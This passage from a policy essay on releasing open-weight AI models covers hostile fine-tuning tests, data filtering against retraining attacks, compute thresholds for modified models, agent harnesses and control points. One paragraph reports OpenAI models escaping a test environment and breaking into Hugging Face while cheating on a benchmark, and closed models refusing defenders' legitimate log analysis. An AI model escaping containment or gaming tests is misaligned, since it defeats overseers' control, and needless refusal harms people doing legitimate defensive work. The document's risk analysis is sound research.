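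OpenAI had already judged o3 below High in both fields. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High either, even after this training.

The design is much better than counting refusals, but it can't establish the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and their tools were simple. They did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data, though an attacker might. OpenAI also designed and judged most of the tests itself, on a model it wanted to release. A small developer could hardly afford to imitate an attacker with millions of dollars, so it would need a safety institute or another outside body to run such tests.

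### How much credit to give filtered training data

Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. Developers can instead try to keep the knowledge out by removing documents that contain it from the training data. If this worked permanently, a developer could count it as a reduction in risk.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, software removed documents that contained at least two terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed 8.4 per cent of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in the final stage. A less strict filter passed suspicious documents from the final stage to a small language model for a second check. That filtering used less than 1 per cent of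 the training compute, and the filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas safeguards added after the main training usually fail within a few hundred. Retraining on ordinary text did not weaken the filtered models' safeguard either, but it quickly undid the alternatives.

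Filtering failed when the researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard blocked this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model. Their tests measured factual knowledge, mostly with multiple-choice questions, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether the models could help with an attack.

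In the follow-up paper *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a ten-thousand-step retraining run against the *Deep Ignorance* models takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip, which costs $50 at $5 an hour. The attack uses about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model.

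In their own experiment, Maiwald and colleagues used models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use such models to predict how a mutation will change a protein, and developers often publish the weights. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without proteins from viruses. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at those proteins but almost no worse at others, and the effect grew with model size. But most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, so the average does not reliably show how filtering affects other viruses.

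Training on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost ability. Even for the largest model, this took at most 12 to 20 hours on one NVIDIA H100 chip and cost at most $47 to $79. By the 6ND formula, that model's original training took about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP. The recovery took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.4 per cent of that.

OpenAI's milder filtering had no visible effect. It roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but the model did as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model that has never seen dangerous material may also fail to notice when someone is using it for harm.

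Researchers are working on stronger protection. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a way to "lock" the weights of models trained on genomes so that retraining recovers less of a restricted ability. It treats locking as one of several layers of protection, none sufficient alone.

Filtering training data is still worth its small cost. Removing a model's refusals takes minutes but can't give it knowledge it never learned, so filtering obstructs casual users who download models with the refusals removed. For an attacker with data and some training skill, it raises costs by perhaps a hundred dollars. How much a developer should rely on filtering therefore depends on which attacker it named at the start.

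### Compare with what is already available

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models, software and information. A model with a dangerous ability may add little risk if people already have that ability. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk. An analyst describes the threat, the risk that exists without open models, and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

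They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Some of the disagreement about open models arose because authors had examined different steps and then argued about the conclusion.

They also worked through two cases of their own. For software that finds security flaws, they judged in February 2024 that open models added little risk, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found considerable added risk, because an open image model can learn to depict a particular person and an amateur can run it on a phone. Withdrawing the general models was no longer feasible, so they recommended action against specially tailored versions and against the images.

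The security conclusion needs to be redone because it was based on the assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. In April 2026, Anthropic said that its closed Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. The method is still useful because it requires an analyst to write down assumptions like this one, which later failed.

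Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models on biology tests. On most tests, at least one of the three scored at or near the level of the version OpenAI planned to release. A version altered through hostile training was generally the strongest open model, and it scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 on SecureBio's tests. But the researchers did not give the Chinese models the same training, so they underestimated what those models could do and probably overestimated what gpt-oss would add. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk.

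The estimated marginal risk of releasing a model's weights depends on what counts as "already available". The provider of a closed model can monitor its use and withdraw it, which isn't possible with a textbook or published weights. Releasing an open model that only matches a closed one therefore still makes the ability permanently available and removes the monitoring. A developer that counts every closed model as part of the baseline will underestimate the marginal risk.

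### How small steps add up

Suppose the best open model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of some dangerous ability, and experts think a model that scores 60 would give a novice serious help. Every developer follows the same rule, which allows them to publish a new model only if it scores no more than 5 points above the best one already public. Four companies in turn publish models that score 45, 50, 55 and 60. Together they reach the level everyone wanted to avoid, though each obeyed the rule, which would have stopped a single company from going straight from 40 to 60.

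In general, if R₀ is the starting level and each release may add at most ε, then after n releases the level Rₙ can be as high as

Rₙ = R₀ + nε

This has no upper limit, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some of OpenAI's results had confidence intervals several points wide, so a 5-point step might go undetected.

Wallace and colleagues saw this danger in their own method. They advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, meaning the level of risk a model reaches regardless of what others have published. In the example, a ceiling of 55 would stop the fourth release even though it adds only 5 points. Developers could also use a fixed baseline, comparing each model with what people could do at a set date or without AI. California's SB 53 similarly does not count information from other foundation models as already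 public.

Someone who would judge releases by marginal risk alone has two reasonable replies. Small steps, unlike a sudden jump, give defenders time to adapt. The substitution argument also applies here, because a company that stops at the ceiling achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model a month later.

The second answer is right for a company acting alone. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic took special precautions with its closed Opus 4 model because it might help someone make biological or other weapons. Within days, DeepSeek published an R1 update that beat Opus 4 on a general index of ability, though that index doesn't measure weapons knowledge. But if every developer reasons that someone else will publish anyway, the ceiling never prevents a release. It does the most good when it applies to whoever would cross it first, which requires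 several developers to accept the same ceiling or a regulator to impose one.

### What openness is worth

Marginal risk alone doesn't show whether a release is worthwhile. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework can't settle a release decision, because it has no way to weigh benefits against risks or to count what people lose when a model stays closed.

Releasing weights has substantial benefits. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own machines without sending private records to another company. Researchers can examine the weights directly and repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Open weights also spare small firms the cost of training, which for Meta's Llama 2 models came to about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. But Kapoor and colleagues note that much research also needs the training data, and that open models do little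 to increase competition among chip makers.

Industry argued for open weights more forcefully in July 2026, when Washington was debating how to respond to Chinese open models. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Palantir and others published an open letter. It launched with 25 signatories, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the letter's text and a count of more than 270 signatories by 3 August. The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, strengthen competition, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. They want governments to avoid premature restrictions, and say defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

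An incident that same month supports the last point. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios's *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that commercial closed models refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse the attack logs. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own servers.

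The open model was clearly useful to Hugging Face, which could also keep its logs in-house by using it. But the closed models failed because their safeguards did not distinguish defenders from attackers. A programme that gave vetted defenders fuller access might have solved that, provided it already existed when the attack came. The attack also complicates the cases for both open and closed weights. It came from models that OpenAI had kept closed, so secrecy alone did not make them safe. But OpenAI could switch off its own agents, which nobody could do with thousands of private copies of an open model.

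The signatories also compare weights with open-source software, where many people find flaws and volunteers repair them, but the comparison is only partly convincing. Programmers can read source code, but nobody can yet read weights well enough to rule out a hidden malicious instruction. Releasing a fixed version also does less good, because software users usually want the new version, while someone who wants to misuse a model will keep the old one.

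Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that increasingly capable open models become harder to control because developers can't revoke or update the weights. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's response, which warned of cyber and biological attacks but added that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". The letter concedes that release is irreversible, and Anthropic doesn't ask for a general prohibition, so the dispute is over how capable a model has to be before the danger outweighs the benefits. The letter gives no figure for that.

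Axios suggests that business interests help predict who takes which side. NVIDIA sells more chips when there are more models to run, while Anthropic and OpenAI make their money by selling access to closed models. The pattern isn't perfect, since OpenAI and Google both signed.

It helps to ask how much openness each benefit requires. A hospital that summarises patient notes can probably manage with a smaller or older model. Vetted access can serve defenders, and some researchers need only a sandbox. But hosting companies can compete on price only if any of them can use the weights commercially, and a start-up needs commercially usable weights to build on a model without its maker's permission. The case for fully releasing the newest model is strongest where a less open option would eliminate the benefit.

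### Choose an option

By this point the developer knows roughly how dangerous the model could become, how much it would add, and which benefits depend on publishing it. Delay is the easiest option to analyse. Let p be the chance that the model has a serious danger nobody has noticed, q the chance that a delay would reveal it in time, and L the extra harm if the weights were already public. If publication brings benefits worth B a month, a delay of T months is worthwhile when

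p × q × L > B × T

Suppose p is 1 per cent, q is 50 per cent and L is $10 billion. The delay then avoids an expected loss of $50 million. If openness is worth $20 million a month, waiting two months costs $40 million, so the delay is just worth it. If a nearly equal model is already public, L might be only $1 billion. The expected saving then falls to $5 million, and the developer should publish without waiting. Nobody can estimate p or L with much confidence, but the formula helps explain why a delay can make sense for the strongest open model but not for the fifth strongest.

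Taken together, the steps suggest a rough rule:

- If the model stays well below the ceiling after hostile training, and similar open models exist, publish it. On OpenAI's evidence, gpt-oss belonged here.
- If it stays below the ceiling but is clearly stronger than any open model, offer hosted access first and publish after a delay.
- If it comes near the ceiling or passes it, keep the weights closed, give vetted users access on the developer's servers, and consider publishing a smaller model.
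- If nobody has tested it properly, treat it as though it might pass the ceiling.

Such a rule is easier to follow when it doesn't lose the developer money, and several American proposals would change the incentives. The leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation among competitors, so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving this protection, called a safe harbor, to companies that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

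Businesses that now build on Chinese models partly because American releases are unpredictable would benefit from a schedule. The outside evaluation would also remove a weakness of the gpt-oss process, in which the developer had the final say. But the institute wants models that beat the Chinese ones, are safe to publish and don't threaten their makers' intellectual property, and it admits that few models may meet all three conditions. A model that beats every open competitor also tends to have a higher marginal risk, unless its developer can hold back the dangerous abilities separately. The experiments on filtering show that it is hard to hold them back permanently. With a date approaching and legal protection at stake, evaluators would come under pressure to pass a doubtful model, so the schedule would need to include an explicit right to miss a date.

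In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), Hedlin argues that an American ban on open models would leave the world with Chinese models that may be less safe. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to companies that deliver open models meeting set standards of performance and safety. Federal agencies would favour such models where they suit the work, and closed developers could sell others the right to train on their outputs. Payment on delivery would reward safety testing directly, provided the standard measured the model with its safeguards removed. Otherwise, a company could earn the money with a model that refuses more often but isn't much safer once someone removes its safeguards.

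In September, Congress was considering the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. According to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), it would promote the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Neither aim helps a developer decide whether a particular model is safe to publish.

### Set a date for review

Every option except full release leaves further release decisions open, so when the developer chooses one, it should also set a date to review the decision. At the review, it can ask whether a comparable model has become public, whether defenders have fixed the flaws that its own model could exploit, and whether vetted users have found new dangers. The answers may justify moving the model from hosted access to open weights, or keeping it where it is.

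Some events should bring the review forward, such as a serious incident or a new training method that makes existing models much more capable. Otherwise, a review every three months seems reasonable, given how closely open models follow closed ones. Findings about risk go out of date quickly. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues found that every model they had tested was well below High in cyber security, and Anthropic's announcement about Mythos came eight months later.

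A published model also needs a review date, even though the developer can no longer withdraw it. If the model proves more dangerous than the tests suggested, the developer can take down its own copy, warn the people who would have to defend against the model, and hold back the next version until it knows what the tests missed.

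## How to cover modified models and the software around them

By the time a developer reviews a model it has published, other people have usually compressed it, retrained it and connected it to new software. Their changes can affect its risks more than anything the developer does afterwards. Rule-makers therefore have to decide who is responsible for a modified model and whether a rule should also cover the software around it.

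### Who answers for a derived model

A rule can make the original developer responsible, make the modifier responsible, or give nobody any new duties. The original developer is easy to find and knows the model best. Before publication, it can also test the model by retraining it as a hostile user would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. After publication, it cannot see or stop what strangers do with their copies. The modifier chose the change, but a popular model can have thousands of modifiers, many of them hobbyists or small firms and some anonymous. Legislators who put duties on modifiers therefore tend to exempt everyone below a second threshold.

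California's SB 1047 would have divided responsibility for modified models between the original developer and those who fine-tuned them. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the bill, defines a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Otherwise, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that "covered model derivatives" did not pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The developer would also have had to be able to shut down the copies it controlled, but not others, so publishing the weights would not in itself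 have broken that duty.

Under the definition, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million or the copy qualified on another ground. The cost threshold excluded nearly all fine-tuning, but the developer's tests had to address every kind of later modification, including the removal of safeguards.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), he asked whether regulators should look at cost and computation or at "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

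The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a relative threshold, under which a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that most fine-tuning will stay below this threshold, and that a modifier above it has to document only its own changes and new training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the AI Act on them.

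The fraction has a simple meaning for a language model. Suppose the original developer trained N active parameters on D tokens, and the modifier trains the same parameters on d more. By the 6ND formula, the modifier's share is

6Nd / 6ND = d / D

Model size cancels out of the comparison, so a modifier crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer used. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that means more than 11 trillion tokens. The Commission chose a relative threshold because a fixed one would apply to people who modify large models sooner than to people who do the same work on small ones.

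Developers of open-weight models don't always disclose their training compute. If a modifier doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines instead use a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. The second threshold is very low. A model with 49 billion active parameters would reach it after about 113 billion tokens of further training.

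### Working through the thresholds

Take an open-weight model with 200 billion active parameters that its developer trained on about 33 trillion tokens, or 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A start-up downloads it and retrains it on a billion tokens of legal documents:

6 × (200 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^9) = 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP

That is 0.003 per cent of the original compute and would cost about $2,000 at DeepSeek-V3's rental price and training speed. The start-up does not become a provider under the EU guidelines. The original developer keeps its duties for the model it published, but nobody has to assess the start-up's legal version as a new model.

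A larger company continues training the same model on 12.5 trillion tokens, using 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 37.5 per cent of the original compute. This costs about $24 million at the same rates. The company becomes a provider. Because the original model was above the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission presumes that the new one also poses systemic risk, so the company must notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks.

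SB 1047 would have covered neither modification, because the original model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The table adds two cases where the rules give odd results.

| Original model | Further training | Share of original | EU guidelines | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 0.003% | Modifier is not a provider | Not covered |
| 4 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 37.5% | Modifier is a provider, with systemic-risk duties | Not covered |
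| 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 20% | Modifier is not a provider | Modifier is the developer of a new covered model |
| 9.7 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 | 5% | Modifier is not a provider, though the total passes 10^25 | Not covered |

In the third case, a fixed threshold covers a very large modification that the relative threshold misses. California legislators tried both kinds. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a draft that set the threshold at 25 per cent of the original compute. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a version with the 3 × 10^25 threshold and no minimum cost for fine-tuning.

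The fourth case starts from a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, just below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Another firm trains it further and takes the total past the threshold. On compute alone, nobody has systemic-risk duties for the resulting model, because the original developer never crossed the threshold and the second firm added far less than a third of the original compute. If three firms in turn each add 30 per cent to the compute behind the model they start from, the total grows by a factor of 1.3^3, or about 2.2, without any of them becoming a provider.

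The Commission has room to correct such results. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, describes the one-third threshold as a presumption within a case-by-case assessment of whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, later guidance from the Commission's AI Office also considers who has operational control of the resulting system. This flexibility helps with a known company but gives small modifiers less certainty.

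### Why a lower line would not be enough

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning compute towards the American threshold of 10^26 operations once it exceeded 15 per cent of the original training compute. They based this on an estimate that fine-tuning with 14.4 per cent of the original compute improves a language model's general performance by about 2 per cent. They noted that the effect on narrow tasks can be much larger.

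Dangerous abilities are often narrow, so adding them can take little training. The attack that restored filtered biological knowledge to the *Deep Ignorance* models used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as their original training. A threshold that low would also cover harmless fine-tuning, including the start-up's legal model if it had used about 19 billion tokens instead of one billion. It would still miss the removal of a model's refusals, which can take only minutes.

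Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a compute threshold with a check on consequences, in which the modifier asks whether the change introduces a new risk or increases an existing one. In one of their examples, which involves no training, a model that looks up a factory's maintenance documents could endanger workers because the documents are out of date. Under their proposal, the original developer would test the model in general conditions, and the modifier would test it for its particular use. If something went wrong, an investigator could run the original and modified versions on the same inputs to see which one caused the fault. Open weights make that comparison easier because anyone can keep a copy of the original.

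A company adapting a model for its customers can do such a check, but an anonymous uploader who has removed a model's safeguards won't. It makes sense to require the original developer to test the cheap modifications it can foresee before publishing the model, and to hold identifiable modifiers responsible for the risks they add, however much compute they use. Most people who only compress a model or adapt it to a harmless task would then need to do very little.

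### Why the size of software reveals so little

Retraining uses compute that someone could count, but tooling mostly doesn't. A program that runs a model loads the weights and generates one token after another. A fine-tuning library calculates how the weights should change and saves the result. The same library can teach a model medical vocabulary or train away its refusals, depending on the text the user supplies.

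Agent software, which researchers also call a harness or scaffold, runs in a loop. It sends the model a task and a list of tools, reads the reply, carries out any command in it, and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop repeats until the model finishes or runs out of budget. The harness also handles input that becomes too long for the model to process at once.

A regulator could count the lines of code or the number of tools, but a higher count doesn't reliably mean a more capable system. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case in which an agent's success rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent after its developers cut its tools from 15 to two. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the same model scored 57.8 per cent with one harness and 52.1 per cent with another that used 65 times as much input text.

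*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU's compute threshold, the revoked American one and Britain's emerging code of practice do not address computation after training, so none of them accounts for the harness someone attaches to a model.

### One model and two harnesses

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, show how much a model's score can depend on its harness, the software around it. The model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and plan. Its score depends partly on how few moves it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7 per cent for the closed model GPT-6 Astra with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

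With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter uses two features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. The two best scores come from different reasoning settings, so it is better to compare the harnesses at the same setting:

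| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

At every setting the adapter run was also cheaper. The best adapter run cost about $19,000, against $26,000 for the best standard run.

OpenAI had described the cause in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in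 this result because it sells access to models with these features, but ARC Prize also found a large effect in its own test of Astra.

The comparison shows that the same weights can perform very differently when the software around them changes. An official who had tested Astra only with the Standard harness would have badly underestimated it. But the adapter may mainly have removed a handicap rather than supplied the missing ability, because OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and the Standard harness removed most of that reasoning.

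The widely repeated comparison of 99.9 per cent for Astra with 7.8 per cent for Sol does not show how much Astra improved on Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the comparison because the first figure comes from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent.

The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, so a gain there may not carry over to hacking or biology. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that writing enough human strategy into a harness can raise the score without improving the model's performance on anything else. To demonstrate this, the benchmark's designers released a harness that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves.

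### What harnesses do for open-weight models

Astra is a closed model, and its provider designed the features that the adapter uses. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can usually read all of its reasoning and feed that reasoning back in, so giving the model a similar memory should take only ordinary code. Tests on open models suggest that the gain is often much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, at least in programming.

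*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran the open-weight models GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling on 642 programming tasks with three harnesses. One harness, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The choice of harness explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the choice of model 2.7 per cent, and the task 32 per cent. The harness had more effect on token use. K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one harness and 2.6 million with another.

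*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on 36 tasks in AI research and development. Changing the harness, the software around the model, moved no model's best score by more than 0.035. For one of the models, Moonshot's Kimi-K2.7-Code, the average score over three attempts rose by about 0.05 with either of the two alternative harnesses, so the software mostly made it more consistent.

*Mingbird* (2026), which presents a harness for small open models on personal computers, cites an experiment with a larger effect. Changing the harness moved a single model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a test of general assistants. Such figures call for caution because part of the measured difference between harnesses may reflect how carefully someone set them up. In one study cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, a harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4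 per cent with a full one.

A harness can also affect whether a model follows rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four open-weight models on 156 banking-conduct cases under each of five harnesses. One Qwen model handled 93.6 per cent of cases correctly when a reviewer step checked its work, but 82.1 per cent when it had to search for the bank's policy. The harness made no detectable difference for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The evidence that the effect varies among models was suggestive but not conclusive.

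On this evidence, a harness matters most when it supplies or withholds something the model needs, such as memory or the relevant policy. Switching between two harnesses that both provide the essentials may make little difference. Officials can't tell from the size of the code which case applies, so they have to test the model with several good harnesses.

Models now write some of this software. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, it built maze solvers and planners for individual games. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), models revised their own harnesses while their weights stayed fixed. The models were good at building harnesses, but the gains often didn't carry over to new games. Of 18 final harnesses that cost less to run than before, only five gained more than five points on games held back for testing. Models can't yet reliably improve their own harnesses, but a list of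 controlled programs would still miss any software a model writes during use.

### Rules by function

If size is not a useful guide, a rule could define the software it covers by what the software does. The best-documented attempt is the 2013 control on intrusion software by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (41 at the time) that coordinates export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Companies were selling governments spyware that could secretly read a target's messages, and some of those governments used it against journalists and dissidents.

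To count as intrusion software, software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or alter the normal path of a program so that it would run instructions from outside. Members controlled the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. The controls therefore did not apply to people who carried an infected phone across a border.

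Security researchers objected that the second part describes how almost any exploit works. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and researchers write exploits to prove the flaw is real. The control on technology could also apply to the explanation a researcher sends to the manufacturer. Wassenaar controls don't cover information in the public domain, so a researcher could publish the flaw for everyone, including criminals, without a licence, but might need one to warn a foreign company privately.

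The US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015 and received hundreds of mostly critical comments. Google said it might have to apply for thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year, citing the difficulty of complying. The department dropped the proposal and sought changes to the Wassenaar text.

In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also excluded software that only installs updates with the owner's permission. The United States finally issued its rule in 2021, with a licence exception for many legitimate exports. The exemptions addressed the worst problem, but they depended on why someone was sharing the information, because its function was the same whatever the reason.

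Controls that define AI tools by function would face the same difficulty. A rule covering software that makes a model refuse fewer requests would apply to tools for stripping safeguards, but also to the code that Wallace and colleagues used to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become. Ordinary fine-tuning libraries can also reduce refusals. China's draft controls on agents specify performance levels as well as functions, which would exclude weak software but not research on strong agents.

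### Rules by intended use

A rule based on intended use applies only to software made or supplied for a harmful purpose. Germany took this approach in 2007, when it criminalised producing or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit certain computer offences. Security professionals feared that the law would cover their own tools. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that the law does not cover a program merely because criminals could use it.

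A definition by intended purpose protects research code much better than a definition by function. It can also cover a seller who advertises a model for writing malware. But harmful purpose is hard to prove, because a supplier can describe a dangerous tool as educational, and a general agent has no harmful purpose until a user gives it one. The EU AI Act also relies on intended purpose when it classifies systems as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. It defines that purpose by the supplier's instructions, advertising and technical documents. These are usually informative for a commercial product, but much less so for a few hundred lines of code on a public website.

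### Rules for the system as deployed

Another approach applies duties only when someone deploys a model, a harness and data together. A bank that uses the Qwen model to serve customers would have to test it with the harness and policy documents it uses in practice, because a result from a different harness might be wrong by more than ten points. Publishing research code would trigger no duty, because it isn't deployment.

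SB 1047 partly followed this logic in its definition of harm. A developer would not have been responsible for harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the software's ability to cause it. An investigator could test the model's contribution by running the software with a weaker model. The answer would be less clear if the harm depended on both the model and the software, just as Astra needed both its own abilities and the adapter to reach 99.9 per cent.

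Duties on deployed systems suit organisations that regulators can inspect. They do little about someone who runs an open-weight agent on private hardware to break into other people's computers, since that person won't register or report the system. Criminal law already covers the break-in. The European Commission describes its regulatory thinking about agents as preliminary, and its AI Office has sought outside technical help in evaluating their safety and security.

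### How the EU treats free components

Under the AI Act, when a company builds a high-risk system, its suppliers of tools and components must agree in writing to give it the information and technical access it needs to comply. Article 25 exempts suppliers who make their tools or components public under a free and open-source licence. The exemption excludes general-purpose models, which have their own rules.

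Suppose a volunteer publishes an agent library and a bank builds it into a system that decides who gets a loan. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, the bank must make sure that the whole system complies. The volunteer has no obligations to the bank, though the Act's preamble encourages such developers to document their work. A company that sells a similar library would have to sign an agreement with the bank. Under the preamble, suppliers don't qualify for the volunteer's exemption if they charge for a component or make money from it in other ways, such as by selling technical support. Posting code on a public repository doesn't count as making money.

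The exemption covers only the component. Under Article 2, a complete AI system loses the benefit of its free licence if someone places it on the market or puts it into service for a high-risk or prohibited use, or if the Act's transparency rules cover it. If the volunteer packaged the library with a model and released the result as a free tool for screening job applicants, they could have the duties of a provider of a high-risk system.

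This protects ordinary research code very well, because the people who write it don't have to predict what others will build with it. But the protection depends on the licence and the final use rather than on how dangerous the component is, so a free program for stripping a model's safeguards qualifies as easily as a free program for drawing charts. A legislator who wanted to cover the first program but not the second would need a separate, narrow offence based on the supplier's purpose, with an explicit exception for safety testing.

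## What can still be controlled after weights are public

A narrow offence of supplying safeguard-stripping software would leave the stripped models in circulation. Nobody can recall those copies, but most people who use a model still depend on someone else, such as a website that stores the file, a cloud company that runs it or an employer that pays for it. Each is a control point, where a government or firm can still refuse, inspect or record something. The last row of the table covers people who cause harm, whom the law can pursue wherever they got the model.

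| Control point | Who can act | What they can see | What a determined user can do | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download platforms | Sites such as Hugging Face | The files, the uploader's account and registered downloaders | Use a foreign mirror, a file-sharing network or a private copy | Mistaken removals and lost research access |
| Cloud firms | Companies that rent out chips or serve models | The customer, the payment, the computing used and sometimes the requests | Use a foreign cloud, a false identity or private hardware | Identity checks and less privacy |
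| Advanced chips | Export officials, chip makers and dealers | New sales and shipments | Use existing chips, smuggled chips or a smaller model | Licences, delays and higher prices |
| Buyers | Businesses and government departments | Their own contracts, and whatever suppliers disclose | Ignore the rule, which binds only the buyers | Fewer and often dearer models |
| People who cause harm | Police, courts and victims | Evidence left by the harm | Stay anonymous or operate from abroad | Very little, if the law protects research |

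### Download platforms

Hugging Face can delete a model's page or make users register before they download. It can also block exact copies by comparing hashes, short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the file's hash, and compressing the model changes nearly all of the file. To recognise altered copies, the site would have to compare the weights themselves or test how each upload behaves.

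Anyone who can run a tool that strips safeguards can make an altered model at home. Removing altered models from well-known sites therefore works mainly against casual users, many of whom would probably not look elsewhere.

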